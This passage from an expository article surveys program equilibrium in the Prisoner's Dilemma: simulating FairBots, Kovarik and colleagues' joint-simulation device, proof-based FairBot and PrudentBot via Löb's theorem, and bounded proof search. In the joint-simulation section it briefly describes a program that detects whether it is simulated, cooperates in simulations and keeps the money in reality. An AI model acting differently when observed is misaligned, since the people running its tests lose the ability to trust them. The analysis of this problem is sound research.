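Player 2's expected payoff is highest at q = 1/4, where it is $2.25. Player 2 would get $2 by always being fair, so it has a reason to cheat a quarter of the time.

In this game, a different pair of programs solves the problem. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4 and never simulates anyone. Player 1's program can then run it twice, with separate random draws, without starting a regress, and send the money only if it is fair both times. If player 2 switched to a program that is greedy with probability q, player 1 would send the money with probability (1 − q)², and player 2 would get

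(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³

which is less than 2 for every q above zero. Player 1 can afford the second simulation because only one side simulates. Which payoffs programs of this general kind can reach without shared draws is still an open question.

### Running cost

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that FairBot can take a long time to run, and Filan makes a similar objection in the interview. As ε shrinks, two FairBots spend longer and longer simulating each other, although they always end up cooperating. Two programs that instead search for a proof that they will cooperate only need to run until they find it.

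One remedy is a larger ε. With the payoffs used here, ε can be as high as 1/3, and two FairBots then need only three calls on average. But a high ε lowers FairBot's payoff against opponents that defect. Against DefectBot, it gets 0.67 when ε is 1/3, compared with 0.99 when ε is 0.01.

Oesterheld replies to Filan that nobody has to run the calls one by one. A compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, often simplifies a program before it runs. It could recognise two FairBots and detect that their chain of calls only passes "cooperate" from one level to the next. For programs with more complicated responses, it could choose the length of the chain at random and calculate the result directly. This works without a general method for proving things about programs, but only for patterns that the compiler is built to recognise.

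The programs that simulate whole histories are much slower. A program in round T + 1 of a two-player game makes 3^T calls, counting its own, or 59,049 in the eleventh round, because each simulated program repeats all the earlier simulations. Although the programs are certain to halt, their average running time is infinite for small ε because the number of calls grows faster than the probability of a long game falls.

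Nearly all of these calls are duplicates. With two players, each earlier round has only two different simulations, so the eleventh round needs 20. If the program stores and reuses each result, a technique called memoization, its average running time becomes finite. That time grows only polynomially in 1/ε if the strategy itself is quick to compute.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

The other complaint is that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could defect and get 5. Filan finds this sad because most things in the world are more like his water bottle than like a strategic opponent, and he doesn't want a program that cooperates with all of them.

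Oesterheld replied that a program that looks like CooperateBot may not be as naive as it seems. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot half the time. The other half, they submit a program that simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. An opponent that defects against both programs gets 5 from the first and 1 from the second, for an average of 3. An opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the other program gets 3 from the first and 5 from the second, for an average of 4. The opponent therefore scores higher by cooperating with CooperateBot, because doing so makes the other program cooperate.

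The player can protect the second program in the same way by adding a third that checks how opponents treat it, and so on. If the player picks each program on this endless list with probability ε(1 − ε)^k, where k is the number of programs before it, the opponent again faces tit-for-tat. The opponent gains 2 from a single defection, and the next program on the list defects in response.

Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on who probably wrote it. Oesterheld would be wary of a CooperateBot submitted by someone who has published on program equilibrium. He guesses that perhaps 30% of the entries in an open tournament would do nothing useful, and he would try to exploit those. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with players who always cooperate, yet people still consider it a reasonable strategy against opponents who think strategically.

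A submitter who does want to exploit CooperateBot could add a test to FairBot:

```
def picky(opponent, me):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    if run(opponent, defectbot) == "cooperate":
        return "defect"
    return run(opponent, me)
```

The new lines check whether the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and defect if it would. DefectBot never simulates anyone, so the test doesn't restart the regress. But it goes badly wrong when picky meets a copy of itself. Picky cooperates with DefectBot by chance with probability ε, and when this happens during the test, the other copy takes it for a CooperateBot. The probability c that picky cooperates with its copy satisfies

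c = ε + (1 − ε)² × c

so c = 1/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, two copies cooperate only about 53% of the time. The submitter can repair this by running the test ten times and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot every time, which a copy of picky would do about once in ten billion tests.

The test is also meant to show whether the opponent would still cooperate if picky defected, but it only shows how the opponent treats DefectBot, a different program. Oesterheld regards checks like this as tricks that catch particular kinds of CooperateBot. He and Filan discuss testing directly for what the opponent would do if picky defected, but Filan doesn't see how to specify a simulation of "a version of me that defects" when the opponent responds to the program's code as well as its output.

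Picky also doesn't do well against the player who submits CooperateBot half the time and otherwise submits the program that checks how its opponent treats CooperateBot. At ε = 0.1, picky gets 4.8 against CooperateBot but only about 1.2 against the checking program. Its average is almost exactly 3, which is what plain FairBot gets from the same player.

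## Letting both players watch a joint simulation

When two FairBots meet, each runs its own chain of simulations, and the two chains usually differ in length. A third party could instead simulate the whole meeting and show both players the same result. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a device that does this. It obtains both players' code, simulates the two players playing the base game against each other, and displays the outcome on a screen. Both players watch the screen before choosing their actions.

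The agents see how both of them behaved but never see each other's code, so CliqueBot has no counterpart here. Kovarik and colleagues also treat the agents themselves, including the simulated ones, as rational players, whereas in a program game the players are the submitters and the programs only carry out instructions.

### Why one simulation fails

Suppose the device simulates one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the simulated agents have no device of their own. An agent could then adopt the rule of cooperating only if its opponent cooperated in the simulation.

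The rule fails because an agent that sees a simulation knows that it is the real agent. Nobody will respond to what it does next, so defecting dominates, as in the ordinary game. Both real agents therefore defect whatever they saw, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The game is equivalent to playing the Prisoner's Dilemma twice with only the second round counting. Cooperating in the simulation does not affect an agent's payoff, so it gives the opponent no reason to trust that agent.

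### Simulations inside simulations

In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device blocks each simulation attempt with probability p.

```
def play(agent1, agent2, p):
    seen = []
    if random() >= p:                  # otherwise the device refuses
        seen = play(agent1, agent2, p)
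    moves = (agent1(seen), agent2(seen))
    return seen + [moves]

def world(agent1, agent2, p):
    return payoffs(play(agent1, agent2, p)[-1])
```

The function `play` returns a list of moves that starts with the deepest simulation and ends with the real agents. Only the last pair of moves determines the payoffs. If the device runs two simulations and refuses the third attempt, the game goes like this:

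| Who acts | What they have seen | Corresponding round of a repeated game | Do their moves determine the payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the deepest simulation | Nothing | First | No |
| Agents in the simulation above it | One pair of moves | Second | No |
| Real agents | Two pairs of moves | Third and last | Yes |

The agents at each level see everything that happened at the levels below them, but they can't see whether there is a level above. An agent that has seen two simulations may be real, or it may itself be in a simulation that other agents are watching.

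If p is 1%, the device runs 99 simulations on average. Because both agents watch the same results, the device needs to run each agent only once per level, for a total of about 200 runs. The programs in the previous section that reconstruct whole histories need far more runs unless they store their results.

### Equivalence to a repeated game

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated version of the base game with a discount factor of 1 − p. This means any given strategies have the same expected payoffs in both games, so the games also have the same equilibria.

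1. Consider a repeated game that ends with probability p after each round and pays the players only for the last round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real choice corresponds to the last. In both games, the chance of exactly t rounds is p(1 − p)^(t−1), and the players in each round have seen all the earlier ones. Every sequence of moves is therefore equally likely in the two games and leads to the same payoffs.
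2. In the infinitely repeated game, a payoff in round t has weight p(1 − p)^(t−1), where the factor p makes the weights add up to 1. This is also the probability that round t is the last. Paying only for the last round therefore gives the same expected payoffs as paying a weighted average over all rounds.

Joint simulation gives the same expected payoffs as the infinitely repeated game, but the payoffs on a particular occasion may differ. Suppose p is 1/2 and both agents cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones. In the infinitely repeated game, each gets a weighted average of 2.33. With joint simulation, each gets 3 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.

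Results about repeated games carry over, including the folk theorem. For any number of players and any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, there is an equilibrium with those payoffs if p is low enough. Kovarik and colleagues wrote that they knew of no full folk theorem for robust program equilibria with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has since proved one for programs that share random numbers, and describes its programs as a decentralised version of the joint-simulation device.

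Shared random numbers alone would not be enough to make players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists have long studied players who coordinate by watching a common random signal, as drivers do with traffic lights. But such a signal, unlike a joint simulation, doesn't depend on what the players do, so each still gains by defecting.

### Cooperation when the device refuses 1% of attempts

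Suppose both agents play grim trigger. They cooperate if they have seen no simulations, or if everybody cooperated in all the simulations they have seen, and otherwise they defect.

An agent that has seen m simulations, all of them cooperative, has to estimate how likely it is to be real. The device runs at least m simulations with probability (1 − p)^m, and exactly m with probability p(1 − p)^m. The agent is real only if the device ran exactly m, so the probability that it is real is

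p(1 − p)^m / (1 − p)^m = p

At p = 1%, the agent is real with probability 1%, whether it has seen no simulations or a thousand.

If the agent is real and defects, it gets 5 instead of 3. If it is simulated and defects, the agents above it see the defection, every later pair defects, and the real payoff is 1 instead of 3. The expected gain from defecting is therefore

0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96

For other values of p, the expected gain is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium for any p up to 1/2. This limit is higher than the limit of 1/3 on ε for two FairBots because grim trigger punishes a defection permanently, while FairBot punishes it only once.

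At p = 1/2, the device runs one simulation on average. Unlike a device that always runs exactly one, it can sustain cooperation, because its agents can never rule out another level of simulation above them.

The argument resembles the one for a possibly simulated player in Newcomb's problem, and it also works under CDT. Unlike superrationality, it doesn't depend on the case for one-boxing, because someone may be watching the agent and will respond to what it does.

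### Beliefs about being real

Halfers and thirders agree about how likely an agent is to be real in the joint-simulation game, because an agent never faces the same situation twice in a single play. Only one level has exactly m simulations below it, so an agent makes at most one choice after seeing m simulations. Halfers and thirders disagree when one agent faces the same situation several times in a single play, as Sleeping Beauty does.

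Kovarik and colleagues show that an agent's beliefs match those of a player in a repeated game. The agent's probability of being n levels below reality is p(1 − p)^n, which is also the probability that a repeated game will continue for exactly n more rounds.

Kovarik and colleagues mention one rule that gives different answers, "single halfing", which favours possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an ordinary repeated game lasts one round or two. In the first round, a single halfer gives the second round a probability of only 1/3. In the joint-simulation game with p = 1%, a single halfer who had seen no simulations would think it about 21% likely to be real. That is still low enough for cooperation, but under this rule cooperation would break down at a p of about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Kovarik and colleagues consider the rule unnatural because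 it gives odd results even in games without simulation or memory loss.

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2002) argues that if Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, he should be exactly as confident of being the duplicate as of being Dr. Evil, because the two are in the same subjective state. Agents in the joint-simulation game don't need this principle when they choose, because those at different levels have seen different numbers of simulations. The 1% comes from the known refusal rate.

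### Voluntary simulation

The device in these examples runs whether or not the agents consent. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Kovarik and colleagues also let the agents decide. At each level, both agents publicly announce whether they consent. If both do, the simulation goes ahead with probability 1 − p.

Any strategy for the original game can be adapted by adding two rules: always consent, and hold anyone who declines to their minimax payoff, whether they declined just now or in a simulation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second rule means defecting, so an agent that declines gets at most 1 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. This is true whether the agent is real or simulated, so it has no reason to decline, whatever it believes about its own level.

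That is fortunate, because agents must decide whether to consent before they have seen anything, when real and simulated agents are in the same position. Halfers and thirders may disagree about the agents' chances at that point, but they agree again by the time the agents choose an action.

In another variant, simulation never fails, but a third party publicly recommends whether to run it, and the agents punish anyone who ignores the recommendation. Kovarik and colleagues also expect the result to hold if only one player has to consent or if the players announce their wishes in turn, but they don't prove this.

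### A limited number of simulations

A real device would have a limited budget, and the chance of another simulation might also fall with depth. The equivalence still holds if this probability varies, provided the process is certain to stop, but the rounds of the repeated game then have different weights.

Suppose the device can run at most three simulations and refuses each attempt with probability 0.2. The number of rounds is one, two, three or four, with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512, which are also the weights of the four rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation unravels, starting with agents that have seen three simulations. Such an agent knows it is real, so it defects. An agent that has seen two knows that an agent that has seen three will defect whatever it does, so it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to agents that have seen one simulation or none. Players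 who know in advance that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times face the same problem.

A limited simulation budget can still help in games with more than one equilibrium. Suppose players of the Prisoner's Dilemma can also walk out. A player who walks out gets 0, and a player who stays while the other walks out gets −1. Both walking out is then a second equilibrium, worse than mutual defection. Suppose also that the device runs at most one simulation and refuses to run it with probability p. The agents can cooperate if they have seen no simulation, defect if they have seen one end in mutual cooperation, and walk out if they have seen any other result. An agent that has seen no simulation and defects gains 2 if it is real and loses 1 if it is simulated, so it cooperates if p is at most 1/3. At p = 1/3, each player's expected payoff is 1.67, compared with 1 from mutual defection.

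In both examples, it has to be uncertain whether the device will simulate. If it always runs as many simulations as its budget allows, only the last round counts, and the game is equivalent to playing the base game once. The March 2024 version of the paper claimed that this case was equivalent to an ordinary finitely repeated game, in which every round counts, but a 2026 revision corrects this.

### Unequal outcomes

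Grim trigger can enforce unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an agent that insists on defecting against a cooperating opponent whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. If the opponent ever refuses to cooperate, the agent defects at every later level. The table gives expected payoffs at p = 1%.

| When the extorting agent defects | Its payoff | The victim's payoff |
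|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 3 |
| After 0, 10, 20, … simulations | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| After any odd number of simulations | 3.99 | 1.51 |
| Always, with the victim also defecting | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are equilibria. In the third, the victim accepts half the value of full cooperation because resisting would reduce its payoff to about 1.

The folk theorem also allows outcomes worse than the equilibria of the base game, but Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make everyone better off in practice. Players would have to hand their decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and they would do so only if they expected to gain. Having this choice keeps them from ending up worse off than without the device, as long as they correctly predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. They can still be extorted, since a player who expects a payoff of 1 without the device would agree to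 use it to get 1.51.

### What the simulated agents want and know

The equivalence depends on simulated agents caring only about the real payoff. An agent that cared about the payoff at its own level would defect, because defecting gives it 2 more at that level and the punishment comes only at higher levels. The assumption can be relaxed somewhat, since a simulated agent that values each unit of the real payoff at c, and values nothing else, still cooperates at p = 1% as long as c is at least 1/99.

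Kovarik and colleagues say they take no position on whether events in a simulation matter in themselves. They want cooperation from agents that are trying to achieve something in the real world. Elga's story relies on a different motive, because in it the authorities threaten to torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. That threat would not sway an agent that cares only about what happens outside the simulation.

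The agents must also be unable to tell whether they are real or simulated. Kovarik and colleagues argue that this is possible for AI agents, which perceive their surroundings only through a stream of bits that a simulation can reproduce. They are answering the objection that it is impossible in principle because a simulated mind would not be conscious. Even if advanced conscious agents could tell the difference, many simpler ones can't.

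They take the practical difficulty more seriously. In their easiest case, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does too. Alice and Bob authorise a trusted third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each submits a program that receives the amounts from the nested simulations and returns a number. Cecile runs the recursion and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. If her computer has no security flaws, neither program can find out whether it is the top-level program or a simulation.

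If the programs instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banking systems. A program that noticed any difference could donate generously in the simulations and keep the money in reality. Kovarik and colleagues leave open how far the method extends to such settings, and whether cryptography could let the players run the simulation jointly without Cecile. They also leave out the cost of each simulation.

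## Using proofs about code in place of simulation

Joint simulation requires a trusted third party, and programs that simulate each other without one need a random way to stop. A program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate needs neither. A short proof can establish what a program returns even when a simulation would never finish in practice, as with the program that counts to 10^100. A proof can also settle a circular question, such as what two programs do when each cooperates only if the other does.

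### FairBot

The standard program of this kind is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014. It differs from ε-grounded FairBot, which runs its opponent.

```
def fairbot(opponent, me):
    if provable(opponent, me, "cooperate"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The function `provable` reports whether Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent returns "cooperate" when it faces `me`. PA can express such statements because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers. In this idealised version, `provable` always gives the right answer, however long the shortest proof is.

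FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because a short proof shows that CooperateBot always cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, because PA doesn't prove false statements. Two FairBots find proofs that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds such a proof, and it looks just as consistent for neither to find one and both to defect. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

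### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ P for "PA proves P", and □P for the arithmetical statement that PA has a proof of P. Löb's theorem states that

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P

In words, if PA proves that P is true if provable, then PA proves P itself.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA already accepts □P → P for every statement P, including false ones. Yet by the theorem, PA can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that PA never proves 0 = 1, so it is equivalent to PA being consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

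The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ meaning "if this sentence is provable, then P". We can construct Ψ using the same kind of self-reference that lets a program reproduce its own source code. The proof starts from the assumption that ⊢ □P → P.

1. If Ψ has a proof, PA can check that proof and so prove □Ψ. Since Ψ says that □Ψ implies P, PA then proves P as well. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so ⊢ □Ψ → □P.
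2. Combining this with the assumption gives ⊢ □Ψ → P.
3. But □Ψ → P is exactly what Ψ says, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, PA proves □Ψ. By step 2, it also proves P.

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Suppose two people independently write FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

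1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately.
4. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The five steps show that the proof exists, so each program's search succeeds and both cooperate. The programs don't wait for each other, because each searches for a proof instead of running the other.

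Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements, since it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate with it. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but ε-grounded FairBot isn't, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot.

Cooperation is *robust* if it doesn't require the two programs' source code to be identical. FairBot's cooperation is robust, unlike CliqueBot's, and FairBot will cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language. The two versions can also use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything provable in some common system where the five steps work. For example, a FairBot whose axioms include "PA is consistent" cooperates with one whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent".

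### How PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot

Like ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and illustrate it with someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could defect by mutating and putting its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the host is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the host should cooperate by spreading the virus.

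PrudentBot therefore adds a second condition:

```
def prudentbot(opponent, me):
    if not provable(opponent, me, "cooperate"):
        return "defect"
    if not provable_plus(opponent, defectbot, "defect"):
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. Unlike the simulating program `picky`, which used a similar test, PrudentBot never misclassifies its own copy as a CooperateBot.

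The function `provable_plus` searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. The extra axiom in PA+1 rules this out, which PA can't do because it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot can then treat FairBot as another FairBot would, and the five steps lead both to cooperate. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

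The table gives the payoffs for all four programs, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| DefectBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four. Some test like its test against DefectBot is necessary for a program to cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a program considers only what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will find that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program. The program can now prove that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with it, and since it considers nothing else, it must cooperate with both.

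No program does best against every opponent, though. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot each score 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice.

PrudentBot can also lose its advantage over FairBot if a strategic player submits CooperateBot. Against a player who submits CooperateBot half the time and the checking program otherwise, PrudentBot averages 3, the same as FairBot.

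### Proof searches with a length limit

No real program can compute `provable`, because no method can determine, for every statement, whether PA proves it. A real program has to stop searching at some point. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters:

```
def dupocbot(opponent, me):
    for text in strings_up_to(k):
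        if is_proof(text, opponent, me, "cooperate"):
            return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The number k is part of the program. The function `is_proof` checks whether a text is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with `me`. This check is mechanical, and the list of texts is finite, so DupocBot always halts.

It is less clear that two DupocBots will cooperate, because the proof they need might be longer than k. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with limited resources. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the case that matters here, if the proof system proves

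□ₖp(k) → p(k)

for all large k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. A single proof of fixed length covers all these values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k down, so the result fits within the limit if k is large enough.

For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate. A proof of this in at most k characters would make them cooperate, so the condition holds. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, conclude that the two programs cooperate for large k. The researchers had asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks what would happen, and about 95% guessed that both programs would fail to find a proof and defect. The most common reason was that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves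 something, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. The self-referring sentence Ψ avoids this regress.

The theorem doesn't specify how large k has to be. But as Oesterheld and Filan note in their interview, the two players don't need to choose the same k, as long as both limits are large enough to allow the proof.

### When a search for defection succeeds

CupodBot, which stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with cooperation and defection swapped. It searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

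Two CupodBots defect against each other for large k, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates, while DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to two CupodBots just as it did to DupocBot, because a proof that they defect would make them defect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that the argument doesn't depend on what the moves are called. A program that searches for a proof that its opponent plays A, and plays A if it finds one, will play A against itself.

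Raising the limit can therefore make two CupodBots worse off. At k = 10, no proof fits, so both cooperate and get 3. Once k is large enough, both defect and get 1. But a low limit lets DefectBot exploit CupodBot. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, while a billion should be plenty.

Another program, CIMCIC, looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. Against an exact copy, the two halves of this statement are equivalent, so the proof is trivial. CIMCIC is unexploitable, and it cooperates with DupocBot for large k.

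The reverse program, DIMCID, looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, once k is large enough. Critch and colleagues had thought it would cooperate with CooperateBot. If DIMCID found a proof, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the conditional would be true whatever the opponent did. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Drescher's agent also lost money because of a conditional with a false "if" clause.

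### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but left this as an open problem. The conjecture would follow if the two had to make opposite moves, because DupocBot is unexploitable and so can't be the one that cooperates. CupodBot is DupocBot with the moves exchanged, but that doesn't prove they make opposite moves, because exchanging the moves in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a statement about one move might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

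Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem for a proof system, which they call S, that treats the two moves alike. S consists of PA and an axiom saying that one move is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which is which. Exchanging the moves everywhere in a valid proof then produces another valid proof of the same length. The outcome follows in four steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
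2. Exchanging the moves turns either statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved a false statement, which is impossible in S.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and their payoffs are 5 and 0.

This holds for every k. Both programs were searching for proofs of true statements, since CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect. For any given k, both statements have proofs in S, but all of them are longer than k. The result settles the conjecture for S, but not for every proof system that Critch and colleagues allow, since they don't require the checker to treat cooperation and defection alike.

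### Proofs that a computer has checked

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the axioms and definitions. They believe they are the first to do this for programs whose proof searches have a length limit.

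The Lean formalization contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the agents. But it doesn't check whether the definitions capture the intended ideas, so readers still have to examine ten basic definitions, including those of a program, its name and the length of a proof. They also have to trust an existing library of mathematical logic.

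About 96,000 of the lines support one step of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system must be able to prove, without using too many symbols, that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to n. For S, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that this is enough.

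### PrudentBot with a limited search

Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with limited proof searches, given the right parameters, but PrudentBot turned out to be difficult. Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded version as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues have since defined one that uses the same limit k for both of its searches. For large k, this version defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, as it should. It is still unknown whether it cooperates with a copy of itself.

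To cooperate with its copy, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because it searches all proofs of at most k symbols and finds none showing that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to prove, also in at most k symbols, that this search fails. S can always prove this by checking each proof in the finite list, but the resulting proof may be much too long. The unlimited PrudentBot could use PA+1 for this test, but just adding a length limit gives no similar shortcut.

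If the proof fits within k, two bounded PrudentBots cooperate, and so do a bounded PrudentBot and DupocBot. If it doesn't, both pairs defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the proof fits, S can prove in about k symbols that no S-proof of about k symbols reaches a contradiction. Logicians don't know whether proofs that short of this claim exist. A submitter who wants assured cooperation with copies should therefore choose DupocBot for now, although it gets only 3 from CooperateBot.

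### Whether provers and simulators cooperate

Two players might submit different kinds of program, one that searches for proofs and one that runs its opponent. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that such programs can cooperate. When DupocBot faces ε-grounded FairBot, the reasoning is:

1. If DupocBot cooperates, then so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates without looking or copies DupocBot's move.
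2. If it is provable that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then DupocBot cooperates.
3. Therefore, if it is provable that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, this is provable, and both cooperate.

CIMCIC needs only the first step, which is the statement it tries to prove. ε-grounded FairBot randomises, but this is not an obstacle because one can treat its random bits as an extra input and prove a statement for every value they could take.

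PrudentBot needs a small change because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and so would fail a test that requires it to always defect. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.9 when ε is 0.1. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only 10% of the time. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot then gets 1.4 and ε-grounded FairBot 0.9, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3.

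If θ is low enough, any two of DupocBot, CIMCIC, this PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, and every such pair is a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length. This probably matters little for DupocBot and CIMCIC, since bounded versions of the arguments are known for their games against each other. It matters more for PrudentBot, because the results for bounded programs leave its cooperation with DupocBot in doubt.

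### Cost

As written, DupocBot is too slow to be practical because it tries every text in order, and a 64-character alphabet gives about 4 × 10^180 texts of 100 characters. By comparison, two ε-grounded FairBots need ten calls on average at ε = 0.1. Against DefectBot, a simulator gets its answer from one short run, while DupocBot has to try every text up to its limit before it stops.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require this order. If the search starts with the proof of mutual cooperation, two DupocBots can finish in a fraction of a second. But the proof has to fit the details of both programs, so this works best when the programmers follow a common standard. Relying on a standard gives up some of the robustness that proofs were supposed to provide. For less uniform programs, they suggest using the search heuristics of existing proof software. They conjecture that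 two DupocBots could then cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

Proofs work better than simulation when the opponent's program is slow but easy to understand, like the one that counts to 10^100. Simulation is better if the code is convoluted but runs quickly.

### Robustness and knowledge of the opponent

Spacing and variable names don't affect either method, but the two fail differently. An ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects, while DupocBot can defect against an opponent that would have cooperated, because it can't find a proof of that cooperation. Critch and colleagues see this as an incentive to write programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. A cooperative submitter whose program is complicated for good reasons could also lose out.

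A simulator needs less information about its opponent than a prover does. It has to be able to run the opponent with the simulator's code as input, but it doesn't need the opponent's source code, so the other player could keep that secret and provide only a way to run the program. A prover needs the full source code, an exact description of how the programming language works, and axioms that prove only true statements about programs.

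Those requirements are hard to meet for most software. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says he likes the proof-based approach but asks which programs we can prove things about in practice. They both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for players who have good reasons to believe things about each other, and Filan isn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

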